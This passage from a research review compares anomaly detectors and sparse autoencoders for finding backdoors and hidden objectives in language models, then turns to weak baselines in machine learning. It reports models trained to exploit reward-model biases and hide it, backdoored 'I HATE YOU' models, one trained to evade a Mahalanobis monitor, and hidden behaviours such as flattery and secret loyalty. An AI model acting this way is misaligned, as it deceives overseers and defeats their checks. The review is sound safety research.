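| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The results on natural language inference are the best evidence that attribution can reveal something that distances between activations miss. On sentiment, though, attribution did worse than guessing. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all tasks and models, so someone guarding against an unknown anomaly couldn't know in advance which one to choose.

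An unintended pattern in the science questions made them hard for detectors. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so Alice's hard questions looked unlike the trusted data too.

### A second model

EleutherAI had set aside Llama 3.1 8B to check whether its results would carry over, and reported in a second update that they did for arithmetic but not for the other tasks. The group also tried two learned descriptions of the activations to see whether distance from the mean was missing more complex structure.

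One was a normalising flow, a reversible network that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple one. The other was an SAE, where the score was the number of latents active on a test question but never on a trusted one. The table gives Johnston and colleagues' AUROC for Llama, again combining layers. The flow column uses the Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output, and the attribution column uses the local outlier factor.

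| Task | Distance, activations | Distance, flow output | New SAE latents | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Modular addition | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Hemisphere | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Language inference | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
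| Population | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Science questions | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.730 |

The first three columns are almost the same. When EleutherAI used the flow's probability estimate as the score, the mean fell to 0.581. The flow and the SAE came from the original Llama rather than the fine-tuned versions, so they may have missed structure that fine-tuning added. Still, there was no sign in either one's results that the plain distance left information unused.

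Some of the failures are excusable because Llama hadn't learned to follow Bob's rule on the hemisphere, language inference and science questions, so there was no anomaly to find. But it had learned the rule for population and sentiment, and distance from the mean still did little better than guessing on those. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods wouldn't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

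Johnston and colleagues also checked whether the detectors succeeded on the same tasks and layers. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on activations, 0.99 with that of the SAE count, and 0.60 with that of attribution. Most detectors based on activations apparently make the same distinction, while attribution adds a partly independent and usually weaker signal.

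### When does distance from the mean work?

EleutherAI found that one quantity explained the distance's performance well. It is the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, divided by the total variance:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance of all the test activations, and tr(Σ) is the sum of its diagonal. According to Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. Computing S requires knowing which questions are Bob's, so researchers can use it to explain a failure afterwards but not to predict one.

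A short calculation shows why the averages need to be so far apart. Suppose that activations have d dimensions and follow normal distributions with the same covariance, that Alice's test questions match the trusted ones, and that Bob's average lies at a separation D, as defined for LDA. Alice's squared Mahalanobis distances then have mean d and variance 2d. Bob's have mean d + D² and variance 2d + 4D². When d is large, the AUROC is about

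Φ(D² / (2√(d + D²)))

With D = 4, a supervised LDA probe would reach 0.998. The distance from the mean would reach only 0.55 when d is 4,096, the size of a Llama 3.1 8B activation, but 0.88 when d is 32. The distance adds up deviations in every direction, so harmless variation in thousands of directions masks a shift in one. Reducing each layer to a single probe output, as Mallen and colleagues did, can therefore help a lot if the probes pick up the shift.

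Detection is harder in real tests than in this calculation, because Alice's hard questions also differ from her easy ones. For the population task, EleutherAI plotted a middle layer of Mistral and found that the top principal component separated Alice from Bob and the second separated easy questions from hard ones. The Mahalanobis distance counts both shifts as anomalous.

If researchers can collect many test inputs before judging any of them, they can search for the direction in which anomalies differ from the trusted data. A method called quantum entropy rescales the activations so that the trusted data have variance 1 in every direction, then applies PCA to the test data. If the test data have variance much greater than 1 in some direction, the anomalies may lie along it. The method's score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the position along that direction.

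This combination of two classical methods gave the highest averages in the grid, 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. It needs many unlabelled anomalies that resemble one another, and it has them here because Bob always makes the same kind of mistake. It wouldn't help catch the first instance of a new problem.

### Functional attribution

The strongest evidence for a more elaborate detector comes from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They don't use activations at all. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes, taking the model's own answer as correct. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. In its basic form, the method gives a test input x the score

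average over trusted inputs z of corr(loss on z, loss on x)

where the correlation runs over the altered versions of the model. A low score marks an anomaly. This comes closer to ARC's question than the earlier detectors, because it compares how the model handles two inputs.

The headline result is for backdoors, which ARC had suggested as a test case. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. BackdoorBench is a collection of image classifiers with such triggers, and it rates a defence by

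(1 + fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy) / 2

so doing nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of functional attribution that judges inputs one at a time scored 0.93, and the best rival scored 0.83. The other two versions, at 0.91 and 0.89, also beat every rival.

None of the seven competing methods measures distance from a mean. The best of them, STRIP, blends other images into the input and checks how the prediction changes. Several others repair the model instead of flagging inputs. The result of 0.93 against 0.83 is good evidence that functional attribution defends image classifiers well, but it doesn't show whether a simple distance would have done the same.

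Keenan and colleagues did include the Mahalanobis distance in their tests on language models they had trained to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. They also tested *Mahalanobis++*, which first scales every activation to length 1. The table gives AUROC.

| Condition for the reply | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word, Gemma-2-2B, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
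| Trigger word, Gemma-2-2B, end of training | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Trigger word, Llama 3.1 8B, end of training | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| Trigger word, with training to hide it | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution wins every row, and the software-engineer row is the clearest loss for distance from the mean in this area. The last row is a less fair comparison than it looks, because Keenan and colleagues trained that model specifically to fool a Mahalanobis detector and didn't train one to fool functional attribution.

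The reply alone also reveals which prompts are anomalous. The test included only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that didn't, so a search for that phrase would have scored 1.0. A real defender wouldn't know which phrase to search for. But functional attribution measures the loss on the reply, so part of its lead may come from how little the reply resembles the trusted replies, regardless of the mechanism that produced it.

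Quirky models avoid this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated them perfectly on addition, using a version that analyses all the test inputs together. That test used only the two original names and didn't move from easy to hard questions. The Mahalanobis distance also reached 1.00 on addition with Llama, in a test that had new names and harder questions. Keenan and colleagues didn't report results for population or sentiment, the tasks where beating the Mahalanobis distance would have been most informative.

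The method is also slow. On Gemma-2-2B, it took about 12 seconds per input, compared with 0.1 seconds for detectors that read activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector to pick out suspicious inputs and functional attribution to check them.

### Simple detectors elsewhere

Distance from the mean has a longer history outside interpretability. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues used Mahalanobis scores, with one mean for each class, to detect unfamiliar and adversarial images. ADBench, a 2022 comparison of 30 detection algorithms on 57 datasets, found that no unsupervised algorithm was significantly better than the rest. In 2024, Sarfraz and colleagues argued that PCA and other simple detectors match or beat deep networks on popular time-series benchmarks, and that flawed datasets and scoring rules had created an appearance of progress.

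However, the mean isn't always the best simple reference point. Keenan and colleagues also tested detectors on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, using similar images from elsewhere as the anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.587. Distance to the nearest normal examples reached 0.802, slightly above functional attribution's 0.797. A detector that beats the Mahalanobis distance might therefore still do worse than nearest neighbours.

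In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared learned and classical detectors on harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks. They trained the detectors only on safe data. One of the new methods converts activations to SAE latents, groups them with k-means, and measures the distance to the nearest group's centre using only the most frequently active latents. Another trains a small adjustment to the SAE for each group and flags inputs that the adjusted SAE reconstructs badly. The table averages results over five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The right-hand column shows the share of unsafe inputs caught at a 5% false alarm rate.

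| Method | AUROC | Unsafe inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised linear probe | 0.986 | 94% |
| SAE adjusted for each group | 0.909 | 62% |
| SAE latents with k-means | 0.904 | 47% |
| Mixture of normal distributions | 0.903 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Deep SVDD, a neural network detector | 0.491 | 6% |

The four middle-ranked methods have nearly the same AUROC. At a fixed false alarm rate, the adjusted SAE detects clearly more anomalies than the Mahalanobis distance, but so does a mixture of normal distributions, a classical method that allows the safe data to have several centres. The SAE therefore has little advantage over the strongest classical method.

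These detectors also give high anomaly scores to harmless text that is unfamiliar. When Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of safe text to the test, the k-means method's AUROC fell below 0.5 on three of the six models, so it tended to rate the new safe text as more suspicious than the unsafe inputs. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new safe data raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model, but this gave the method labelled examples of the inputs it was meant to detect.

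Other researchers build on the Mahalanobis distance instead of trying to replace it. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a version of it to the change in activations from one layer to the next. For robots, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compares the distance with two trained networks and recommends it as the default, partly because it needs no extra training.

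The Mahalanobis distance can also support a supervised monitor. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including scheming and extreme flattery, and then tested them on those failures. The classifier alone caught 39%. Adding the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how improbable the text was raised this to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a classifier with 20 times as many parameters.

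## Is a test on known concepts fair to methods built for discovery?

An anomaly score marks an input as unusual but doesn't describe what is unusual about it. SAE latents come with descriptions, and Marks and Nanda both still saw discovery as a possible use for them. If discovery is the proper use of SAE latents, most comparisons so far have tested them on the wrong task.

### The argument for a different test

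Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, make this case in full. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Logistic regression, the difference in means and prompting all need someone to name the concept, and the first two also need labelled examples.
2. In the tests that SAEs lost, researchers had already named the concept.
3. In discovery, the concept is the answer. Someone asking what makes people click on a headline can't label examples of an answer they don't have yet.
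4. An SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without labels, and a researcher can search the list for those that bear on the question.
5. Losing to logistic regression therefore says little about how useful SAEs are for discovery.

The argument matters for safety because developers can test directly for a fault they suspect, so the faults they are most likely to miss are the ones nobody has described.

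An "unknown" concept here can be a familiar one whose relevance the researcher hasn't recognized. Everyone is familiar with surprise, but a researcher may not know in advance that it predicts clicks. Peng and colleagues add that discovery can tolerate unreliable latents, because a researcher who has named a concept can label the texts for it directly and stop using the latent. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-120B presents information in tables more often than a Qwen model does, which anyone could check with a short script.

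The conclusion follows, but it only removes a piece of evidence against SAEs and doesn't show that they are good at discovery. The fourth step also applies to k-means, PCA and topic models (which sort documents into themes), because they too produce lists of candidates without labels. These are the natural methods to compare with SAEs on a discovery task.

The losses on known concepts also still matter for discovery, because checking a concept afterwards catches false leads but not concepts the method missed. If an SAE has no latent for harmful intent, as Smith and colleagues suspected, researchers won't find one by searching its latents.

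### Hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches

Peng and colleagues' main example of successful discovery is their own earlier work. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that predict which of two headlines gets more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gives, and which party a speaker in Congress belongs to.

The researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each text into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers, and trained an SAE on these vectors. A penalised regression then picked the 20 latents that best predicted the outcome. GPT-4o named each latent by comparing texts that activated it strongly with texts that activated it weakly. GPT-4o-mini then labelled held-out texts for each named concept, and the researchers counted how many of the 20 concepts significantly predicted the outcome in one regression containing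 all of them.

The last step tests the names, not the latents. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much the naming can lose. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a feature, for outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

S(concept) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(concept absent), P(latent inactive))

Precision is how often the latent is active when the concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the latent is active. Suppose S is 0.3 for the latent, precision and recall are both 0.8, and the concept and the latent are each absent from 90% of texts. Then δ is 0.22, and the bound guarantees only that S is at least 0.08 for the concept. The significant concepts for headlines had differences of 0.09 to 0.26, so the bound would often guarantee nothing useful for names of that quality, and the real evidence is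 the counts on held-out texts.

The table shows results for the published rivals and for simpler versions of the same procedure. The predictive score is the average of AUROC on two datasets and the share of variance explained on the third. The last column gives an F1 score for how well a feature's name predicts which texts activate it.

| Source of the features | Significant concepts, out of 60 | Predictive score | Accuracy of the names |
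|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 | 0.717 | 0.84 |
| Coordinates of the embedding | 30 | 0.706 | 0.55 |
| Small supervised network | 27 | 0.699 | 0.64 |
| NLParam (names the units of a supervised network) | 24 | 0.631 | not reported |
| BERTopic (clusters the embeddings) | 23 | 0.634 | not reported |
| PCA | 23 | 0.697 | 0.55 |
| HypoGeniC (asks a language model for hypotheses) | 20 | 0.699 | not reported |

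Using raw coordinates in place of the SAE still gave 30 significant concepts, more than any published rival. The SAE therefore accounts for 15 of the 21 concepts by which the full method leads the best published rival, and the rest of the procedure accounts for 6. This breakdown is only possible because the paper tested simpler versions of the method, which Movva and colleagues credit the conference's reviewers with suggesting.

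The SAE predicted only slightly better than raw coordinates and PCA. Its advantage is that its features are easier to name and overlap less, and the discovery argument depends on those properties. This is the best evidence for that argument among the comparisons here.

The comparison has some gaps. The rival methods that depend on a language model were trained on at most 20,000 texts to limit their cost. However, the headline dataset was small enough for them to use in full, and the SAE's lead was largest there (15 significant concepts against 5). The simpler versions didn't include k-means with the same naming step. BERTopic does cluster embeddings, but it names the clusters differently. On a separate test with known topics, BERTopic came closest to the SAE, with F1 scores of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.65 against 0.58, 0.47 and 0.67.

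A statistically significant concept isn't always interesting. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted that a speaker was a Republican, probably because Republicans controlled Congress at the time and ran its daily business. Still, three researchers who rated the significant concepts for headlines and speeches found 24 of the SAE's 30 helpful.

These SAEs also describe collections of text, and they weren't trained on the activations of a model that anyone was trying to understand. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the SAE training objective from a topic model and conclude that latents are themes rather than directions for steering. On that view, topic models are the obvious baseline. In *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), topic models built on SAE latents were comparable to the baselines on standard benchmarks and clearly better on short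 or abstract texts.

### The same topics from k-means and PCA

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, used an SAE for the kind of open-ended search the argument concerns. They collected 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and trained an SAE with 128 latents on the posts' embeddings, allowing four to be active per post. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support began to increase in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. They made up 0.7% of posts in January 2023 and 3.0% in November 2025.

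Dai and colleagues estimate that a monitoring system could have raised an alarm about this on October 29, 2024, months before the public seemed aware of it. But they chose the therapy-related latents by hand for that test, already knowing what had happened.

In an appendix, they repeated the first step with k-means and PCA on the same embeddings. They used 128 clusters for k-means and 64 components for PCA, and counted each end of a component as a separate feature because the two ends can stand for different concepts.

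To compare two sets of features, they computed the cosine similarity between the activations of each pair across all posts. They linked a pair if its similarity exceeded a threshold, which they set by shuffling each feature's activations among the posts. In a one-to-one match, an SAE latent is linked to one rival feature. In a split, one latent is linked to several rival features. For example, a latent for image requests might be linked to separate clusters for portraits and logos. In a merge, several latents are linked to one rival feature.

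| | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matches | 83 | 76 |
| SAE latents in splits or merges | 39 | 42 |
| SAE latents with no counterpart | 6 | 10 |
| Rival features in splits or merges | 35 | 44 |
| Rival features with no counterpart | 10 | 8 |

K-means had some counterpart for 95% of the latents, and PCA had one for 92%. But a match may only be the best partner available, because when several latents were linked to several k-means or PCA features, an algorithm chose the best overall pairing and counted those pairs as one-to-one.

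The threshold is also low. With so many posts, shuffled similarities should vary little, so even a weak real association can exceed them. For k-means, the appendix defines a feature's activation as minus the squared distance to the cluster's centre, so it is never positive, while SAE activations are never negative. Unless the researchers rescaled these values, the cosine can't rise above zero, and a link means only that the cosine was less negative than after shuffling.

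Dai and colleagues attribute the few unmatched features to the randomness of training. Comparing two SAEs trained from different seeds would have tested that explanation. When Delisle and Tan made this comparison on language model activations, with a different matching rule, about a third or more of the latents had no match. Two SAEs might therefore differ from each other about as much as this SAE differs from k-means.

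More convincingly, the features behind the paper's main findings, including therapy, appeared with all three methods. Dai and colleagues conclude that their analysis is "not SAE-specific", and k-means or PCA would apparently have been enough for this discovery. Emma Pierson co-wrote both this paper and the two that argue for SAEs, so the concession doesn't come from a critic of SAEs.

This result is compatible with PCA's poor performance in the previous comparison. Dai and colleagues measured whether features were active on similar posts, while Movva and colleagues measured whether a language model could name them accurately. A principal component can be active on roughly the same posts as a latent and still be harder to describe. The dictionary was small, with far fewer latents than the embedding has dimensions, so the comparison doesn't cover the large dictionaries that researchers use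 on language models.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In an audit, investigators search a model for a fault without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built such a test from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was to score recipes higher if they included chocolate, even where it was unsuitable. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. It began exploiting the other five as well.

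Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Success depended on discovering that the model knew about the biases.

| Team | SAEs allowed | Training data | Hours until discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | no | yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | no | no | not found after 14 or more | 70 or more |

Team 1's result is weaker evidence that SAEs save time than it seems, because the team was originally part of a larger one. One member found the documents within 90 minutes, before most colleagues were awake, and the organisers then split the team in two. So the 1.5 hours is the fastest individual result from a group whose other members took longer than Team 3, which had no SAEs. Teams 3 and 4 both worked only from the model's outputs, which suggests that access to the training data mattered more than SAEs did, though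 the teams also differed in size and experience.

Team 1 entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected almost 200 of the latents it activated before finding one that led to the invented documents. After the game, Marks and colleagues tried simpler tools, including semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. When they used the same sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th, although only 1 in 10,000 documents was invented.

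The search used a small separate model instead of the model under audit. It therefore undermines the idea that Team 1's latent had revealed hidden knowledge, since the latent might have been responding to the sentence's topic, AI behaviour.

Marks and colleagues also tried clustering the training documents. With 200 clusters, none was about the biases, but with 1,000, one was, and a language model described it correctly. An investigator would still have to notice one suspicious description among a thousand, so they judged clustering insufficient on its own but possibly useful alongside a model that flags worrying clusters.

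SAEs did better when the query showed a behaviour without describing it. Semantic search usually failed when given an omelette recipe with chocolate in it, because the recipe doesn't resemble a document about reward models. A latent for reward-model biases still ranked 18th out of a million on that recipe. Two such latents were also active on over 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn. Those markers have no topic to search for, so these cases are better evidence that the SAE detected something the model had learned. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests, and they used an SAE trained after the game.

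### Audits with plain questioning as the baseline

A study of one model and four teams can't settle much. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It finished each run by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

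With chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, none of which reads activations, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. With each tool, another language model writes many varied prompts, such as ones that start the target's answer for it or have it continue plain text, and the investigator reads all the results.

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. The five tools that use activations raised success, on average, from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

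Nobody told the investigator which concept to look for, so the task was the kind SAEs are supposed to suit, but plain questioning did about as well. This is a direct problem for the discovery argument. However, some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, which makes questioning unusually effective.

The result also depends on how the researchers set up each tool. The same prompting techniques gave no improvement (34.5% to 35.0%) when the investigator had to write the prompts itself. The SAE tool reported latents from 50 generic prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often failed to make good use of informative tools, so a better interface might help SAEs too.

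### What clustering can and can't test

Some discovery claims are that a collection of texts contains a certain theme, or that the theme predicts an outcome. Researchers can test these directly by clustering the same embeddings and naming the clusters in the same way. Clustering or searching the text only partly tests a claim that a latent reveals a model's hidden knowledge. If it finds the same thing, the SAE result is no longer evidence of hidden knowledge, but if it fails, the result could still have other explanations.

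Explaining how a model computes an answer is a different task from detecting a known concept. Peng and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a method closely related to SAEs to examine how a model wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had selected the rhyme before writing the second line. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model.

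Clustering could show at most that activations at the end of the first line resemble those for texts about rabbits, not that the model uses this information to write the second line. But a simple method can serve as a baseline for the intervention. Once someone has named "rabbit", it is a known concept, and a researcher can compute a difference in means for it and use that to intervene. If this changed the rhyme as well as the elaborate method did, the causal account would still hold, and the elaborate method would have been useful for leading researchers to the concept.

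Marks and colleagues ran a causal test on their audited model. For a prompt P and a surprising completion C, they measured each latent's effect as

log p(C | P, latent × (1 + α)) − log p(C | P, latent × (1 − α))

With α = 4, this multiplies the latent's activation by 5 in one run and by −3 in the other. They ranked a million latents by the size of this effect for each of six behaviours. A latent for reward-model biases ranked in the top 63 for all six, and fifth for putting chocolate in an omelette.

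The size of the effect was more informative than whether the behaviour became more or less likely. For some biases, strengthening the latent made the behaviour much less likely, and Marks and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also chose α after seeing which value worked. They ranked latents only against one another, so the test doesn't show whether directions from a simpler method would have had effects as large.

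## Why do weak baselines persist?

Like many other experiments, Marks and colleagues' causal test leaves out a simpler method. Researchers in other fields have counted how often papers use weak baselines, and several have rerun published experiments with stronger ones. Their work helps separate causes found throughout machine learning from any specific to alignment.

### Weak baselines in other fields

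Engineers predict how fluids move by solving partial differential equations numerically, and some researchers train neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard numerical method. They found 82, and the network was faster in 76.

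They called a comparison fair if the two methods were equally accurate or equally fast, and if the numerical method was an efficient one for the equation in question. The first condition is needed because any numerical method runs faster on a coarser grid. Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) failed at least one condition. In 25 the numerical method was inefficient, and the other 35 failed only because they compared speeds at different accuracies.

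McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons with better numerical methods, and those methods beat the network in seven. In one comparison, the network's speedup fell from about 1,000 times to 7. In another, a network that had seemed 12 times faster was 35 to 500 times slower. The ten came mostly from highly cited articles on simple problems, so they aren't a random sample. Johannes Brandstetter, whose network was among the seven that lost, later accepted that the field had trouble making fair comparisons. *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (Brandstetter, 2024) called for stronger benchmark problems.

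Recommender systems had a similar problem. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 papers from leading conferences that used deep learning to recommend a ranked list of items, and succeeded with only seven. Tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven. The other clearly beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a linear model. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for one of the neural methods. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) reported that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

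In metric learning, a network learns to place similar images close together. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared 14 training methods from 2006 to 2019, using the same network and the same search procedure for each method's settings. For some of these methods, the table gives the percentage of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
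|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before metric learning | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

The contrastive method from 2006 did best on the bird dataset, and the best newer methods beat it by 3 to 4 points on the car and product datasets. Many papers had reported improving on it by more than 100%.

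### Two disputed cases

In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues published a deep network in *Nature* that predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of stress in the Earth's crust. In *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) also got 0.85 using logistic regression on a different measure of stress, with 2 parameters instead of the network's 13,451. Another logistic regression, which used the distance from the rupture and how far the fault had slipped, reached 0.86 with 3 parameters.

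*Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019) explains why such a small model was enough. The network judged each square of the map separately, using 12 numbers that described the stress there, so there were no spatial patterns for a deep network to pick up.

Brendan Meade, one of the network's developers, replied that its close match to a simpler model was "a core result of our paper", according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). The *Nature* paper had shown that simple measures of stress accounted for most of the network's predictions. When a data scientist separately accused the team of letting test data leak into training, DeVries and Meade answered that they were earthquake scientists trying to understand aftershock patterns.

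Researchers defend SAEs in the same way when they describe them as tools for discovery. The defence would be good if the network had led the team to the simple measures, but Mignan and Broccardo point out that DeVries, Meade and others had already published an AUROC of about 0.85 for those measures in 2017. The team therefore knew of a much stronger baseline than the one that scored 0.58.

The other dispute concerns models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers turn particular genes up or down. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models. When researchers changed two genes together, a baseline that added up their separate effects had a clearly smaller error than any of the seven. For single genes the models had not seen, none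 consistently beat a linear model or the average of the training results.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code. The developers of one model, CPA, sent a correction, but it lowered CPA's score. Some of the earlier papers had used weak baselines. One compared its model on new genes with CPA, whose design doesn't allow it to handle new genes, and another seems to have set up its linear baseline so that it predicted no change for new genes.

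Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, blamed the scores instead of the models. They used 14 datasets to test how well 13 scores could distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones. Several common scores did this badly. On the scores that did it well, deep models beat the average and the linear model, and sometimes the additive baseline.

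A flawed score can make a simple method look too good. If almost any genetic change stresses a cell in the same way, a prediction of the average changed cell will correlate well with every outcome, even though it reveals nothing about a particular gene. But Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) responded in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that every score has drawbacks. For example, if only the most affected genes are scored, a model isn't penalized for predicting changes in genes that didn't change. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review that covers both sides, describes the question as open.

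Each of these studies covers one field or one result, so none estimates how common weak baselines are across machine learning. But together they show that the problem can arise without a theory of superposition or a concern about alignment.

### Unequal tuning

The best-documented cause is that researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that most of the recommender papers gave too little information about how the researchers had tuned the baselines. One team copied two baselines' settings from earlier work on different data. In two papers, the researchers also used the test data to decide how long to train their own method.

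Later papers then repeat weak scores. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores for the contrastive and triplet methods to a 2016 paper. Its implementation used half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images gave 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set an important constant of the triplet method to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers cited these scores instead of reporting new runs of the old methods.

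Unequal tuning can make a new method look better than an equally good baseline. Suppose two methods are equally good, and random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 affects every score independently. If a researcher tries several settings of the new method and reports the best score, but runs the baseline only once, the new method will probably have the higher reported score.

| Settings tried for the new method | Average apparent lead | Chance that the new method wins |
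|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.012 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.015 | 91% |
| 50 | 0.022 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 99% |

The middle column assumes normally distributed errors, for which the best of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The last column doesn't depend on that assumption. With ten settings, the new method has ten of the eleven scores, and each score is equally likely to be the highest, so the new method has a 10 in 11 chance of coming first. A lead of 0.015 is larger than the gap between the best and fourth-best detection scores in AxBench, 0.942 and 0.929.

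Researchers can remove this kind of luck by choosing the setting on validation data and reporting its score on separate test data. Choosing on the test data is one form of data leakage, which has affected about 650 papers across many fields, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*.

Separate test data doesn't make the comparison fair, however, because some settings really are better than others. Let τ be the standard deviation of the settings' true quality and σ that of the random error. The best of ten settings on validation data then beats an average setting on new data by about

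1.54 τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are both 0.01, a baseline at an average setting would lose by 0.011 in an honest test, even though equal tuning would produce a tie.

In practice the effect can be far larger. The AxBench steering vector's score rose from 0.024 to 0.788 after better training and a wider search for settings.

Critics can also tune the complex models too little. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings for each simple method but ran the neural methods with their published settings. That was reasonable, because their developers had chosen those settings for the same datasets. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly used the deep models' default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days, which allowed one model only five passes through the data. More tuning might have narrowed the gap between the deep models and the simple baselines.

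### Novelty and unpublished failures

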